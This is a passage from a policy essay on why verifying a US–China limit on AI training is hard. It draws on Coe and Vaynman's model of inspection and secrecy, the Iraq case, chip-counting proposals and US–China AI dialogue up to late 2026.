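Saddam Hussein's own staff were another obstacle. Senior officials spent hours pleading with subordinates to cooperate, some of whom still refused. A few people hid centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said the weapons were gone.

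*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the case, accepts much of this but argues that it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. It points out that the Clinton administration made clear, especially after 1998, that sanctions would remain as long as Saddam ruled. Iraq therefore had little to gain from complying. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) contrasts scholars who think the weapons were the main reason for the war with those who think Washington mainly wanted to preserve its dominance. If the second group is right, better proof might not have prevented the invasion, though it would have made the war harder to justify.

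A Chinese declaration of AI chips could have a similar problem. Smuggled chips may supply about a third of China's computing power, and a company that owned some might hide them even if Beijing ordered full disclosure. An American inspector who found them would not know whether the company or the government had lied. An amnesty for everything declared by a first deadline would help, but only if Washington promised not to use the declaration to shut down the suppliers.

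### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's model explains why a state with nothing to hide might still keep inspectors out. Two states, A and B, bargain over something they both want. B could arm in secret, which A wants to prevent. Since an arms race would hurt both, A can offer B a better share in return for not arming and still be better off.

B can stay closed or open itself to inspection. In each period it can also pay a cost k to try for new weapons, with a chance λ of success. Success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. B complies if

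δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the agreement saves the two states, and so the most that A can offer as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the weapons than if A caught and punished it. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts payoffs in the next period. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, since the attempt is exposed if it succeeds or if A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain. The condition therefore sets a minimum for τ, much as the deterrence threshold set one for q.

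But inspectors learn more than whether B is arming. They may find out which buildings to bomb or how the ruler's bodyguards work. If they learn enough, A will do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so B will refuse to let them in. This limits how open B can be. If that limit is below the minimum openness A needs to detect cheating, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, the two states could always agree, however tempting cheating was, because B could let A look everywhere.

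Saddam had good reason to worry, because Washington was supporting plots against him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden his weapons programs also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programs without learning about his security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. That is probably too strong, since Braut-Hegghammer found other reasons for Iraq's evasions, and the wide access Iraq gave in the last months before the war did not prevent it.

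Democracies have refused inspections for the same reason. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept such inspections of its own. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

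Coe and Vaynman expect the danger to be greater in a closed state, where outsiders know less to begin with and the military often owns the sites. A closed state would then need inspections more than an open one to prove its innocence, and would also have more to lose from them. They also predict that open rivals will make arms agreements with each other more often than closed rivals will, but they leave testing this to later research.

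### Where AI fits

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe examined 24 military technologies to see which ones allow agreements. They asked how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

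| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements with limited inspection |
| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

AI as a whole belongs in the bottom right corner. The same model can help a company or an army, and a growing part of the economy uses AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks the computing power for large training runs is more promising because data centers are easier to observe. But one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so an inspector checking the size of a training run could learn about all of them.

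Inspections in the United States could expose the training methods that American developers guard closely, which would be valuable to China. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's expectation that civilian sites in open societies hold fewer sensitive secrets. Inspections in China might reveal which chips were smuggled and how well Huawei's chips perform, and Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls.

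Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help. Daley warns that software that can detect a forbidden training run in a stream of records could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state may then restrict what it shares, which leaves its rival with more doubt and leads it to ask for more access. Daley wants a system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what information leaves the building. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

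### The view from Beijing

American writers usually describe the closed state as the problem. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each see the other as the problem.

China has reason to suspect the United States of secrecy. It cannot demand the chip records that the U.S. government can, and the most advanced American models belong to companies that disclose little about how they train them. Chinese diplomats also regularly criticize the United States for blocking inspections under the germ-weapons treaty in 2001.

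The fear that inspectors will spy has a basis in experience. AFSA, the association of American diplomats, reports that American scientists and intelligence staff toured nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities at the invitation of a Chinese physicist. What they learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely. Some former American officials now recommend AI talks partly for what the United States would learn, including about China's vulnerabilities, an argument quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials could reasonably read that argument as a warning that the talks would be used to gather intelligence.

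Chinese officials may also doubt the motive for a limit. A column in Jewish World Review argues that China takes AI risks seriously, but that it is difficult to persuade its officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. Even with perfect verification, a limit that froze the United States and China at their present levels would preserve an American lead.

Chinese researchers have nevertheless been working with foreign colleagues on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, examines what such cooperation could and could not achieve. It divides methods into oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure, and calls for research that both countries could trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and still need testing, and officials and companies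 would have to help find arrangements both countries could accept.

Dong's article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, emphasizes technical proof. Cryptography can already show an outsider that some event took place on a computer without revealing a model's weights or data, which would suit a government that fears spies. But cryptography cannot reveal computers that the government never declared, so other countries would still have to look for secret data centers.

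### More inspections for the closed state

The most direct remedy would be to inspect a closed state more often. In the earlier example, outside channels had a 50 percent chance of finding the open state's program, and its total chance of detection was 73 percent. To match that total in the closed state, outside channels would need a 71 percent chance of finding the program. If they detect programs at a steady rate, that rate would have to be nearly 80 percent higher than in the open state.

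Few governments would accept that openly. Germany after the First World War and Iraq in 1991 submitted to one-sided inspections because they had lost wars. Even equal numbers are hard to negotiate. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

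A general rule might be more acceptable than an inspection quota for a named country. States that published permits, electricity records and chip sales could earn fewer inspections, whatever their political system. China could then choose between publishing more and admitting more inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reduces routine inspections in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

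### Surprise visits and equal rights

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site a government has not declared. It would help most in a closed state, where no local newspaper is likely to report what a new building is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request one, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Publicly accusing another government can damage relations with it, and a visit that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

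For AI, the value of such a visit depends on the type of violation. Nobody can clear a 50-megawatt data center of chips overnight, so inspectors would probably find an undeclared site if they looked in the right place. They might not learn what it had been used for, because operators can stop a training run and delete the files in minutes.

Giving both countries identical inspection rights would be easier to defend politically, but Americans would probably learn more from each visit to a Chinese site than the Chinese would from a visit to an American one. The United States also has far more computing power to be inspected, so with ten visits a year each, American inspectors could cover a larger share of China's capacity than Chinese inspectors could of America's. China might then ask for visits in proportion to computing power, which would send most of the inspectors to the United States.

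A neutral inspectorate could keep most of its findings secret and report only whether each state had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both governments trust the inspectors to report violations and to keep spies out. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq makes it harder to promise that spies will be kept out.

### Counting chips

Rules about conduct, such as a ban on training models to design weapons, require inspectors to see what the computers are doing. A limit on the number of chips in each country requires inspectors only to count the chips. Such a limit would resemble the warship treaties and depend less on insiders, the source of the open state's disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, gives a fairly optimistic assessment of rules for data centers, suggesting that verifying them could be possible within a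 few years if governments make a serious effort.

The disadvantage of a ceiling on AI chips is that it could harm everyone else who uses them. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers between the wars could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have been too great. A low ceiling on chips would likewise shut down ordinary services, while a high one would leave plenty for a covert project. Inspectors would then again need to know what the chips were being used for.

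Chip limits still look like the best available way to reduce the difference between open and closed states, but governments would have to revise them often as algorithms improved.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit its training. A November 2024 agreement covers only the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends building on that agreement.

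A May 2026 summit in Beijing produced a plan for a new dialogue on AI. In July, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced it as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue and an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

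According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen in November, he and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

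An incident channel could prevent misunderstandings, such as one country mistaking an accident for an attack. But each government decides what to report through it, and a government training AI covertly would not report doing so. IFP has recommended using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. So far the two governments have announced no inspections, no exchange of data on chips and no limit on AI training that inspectors could check.
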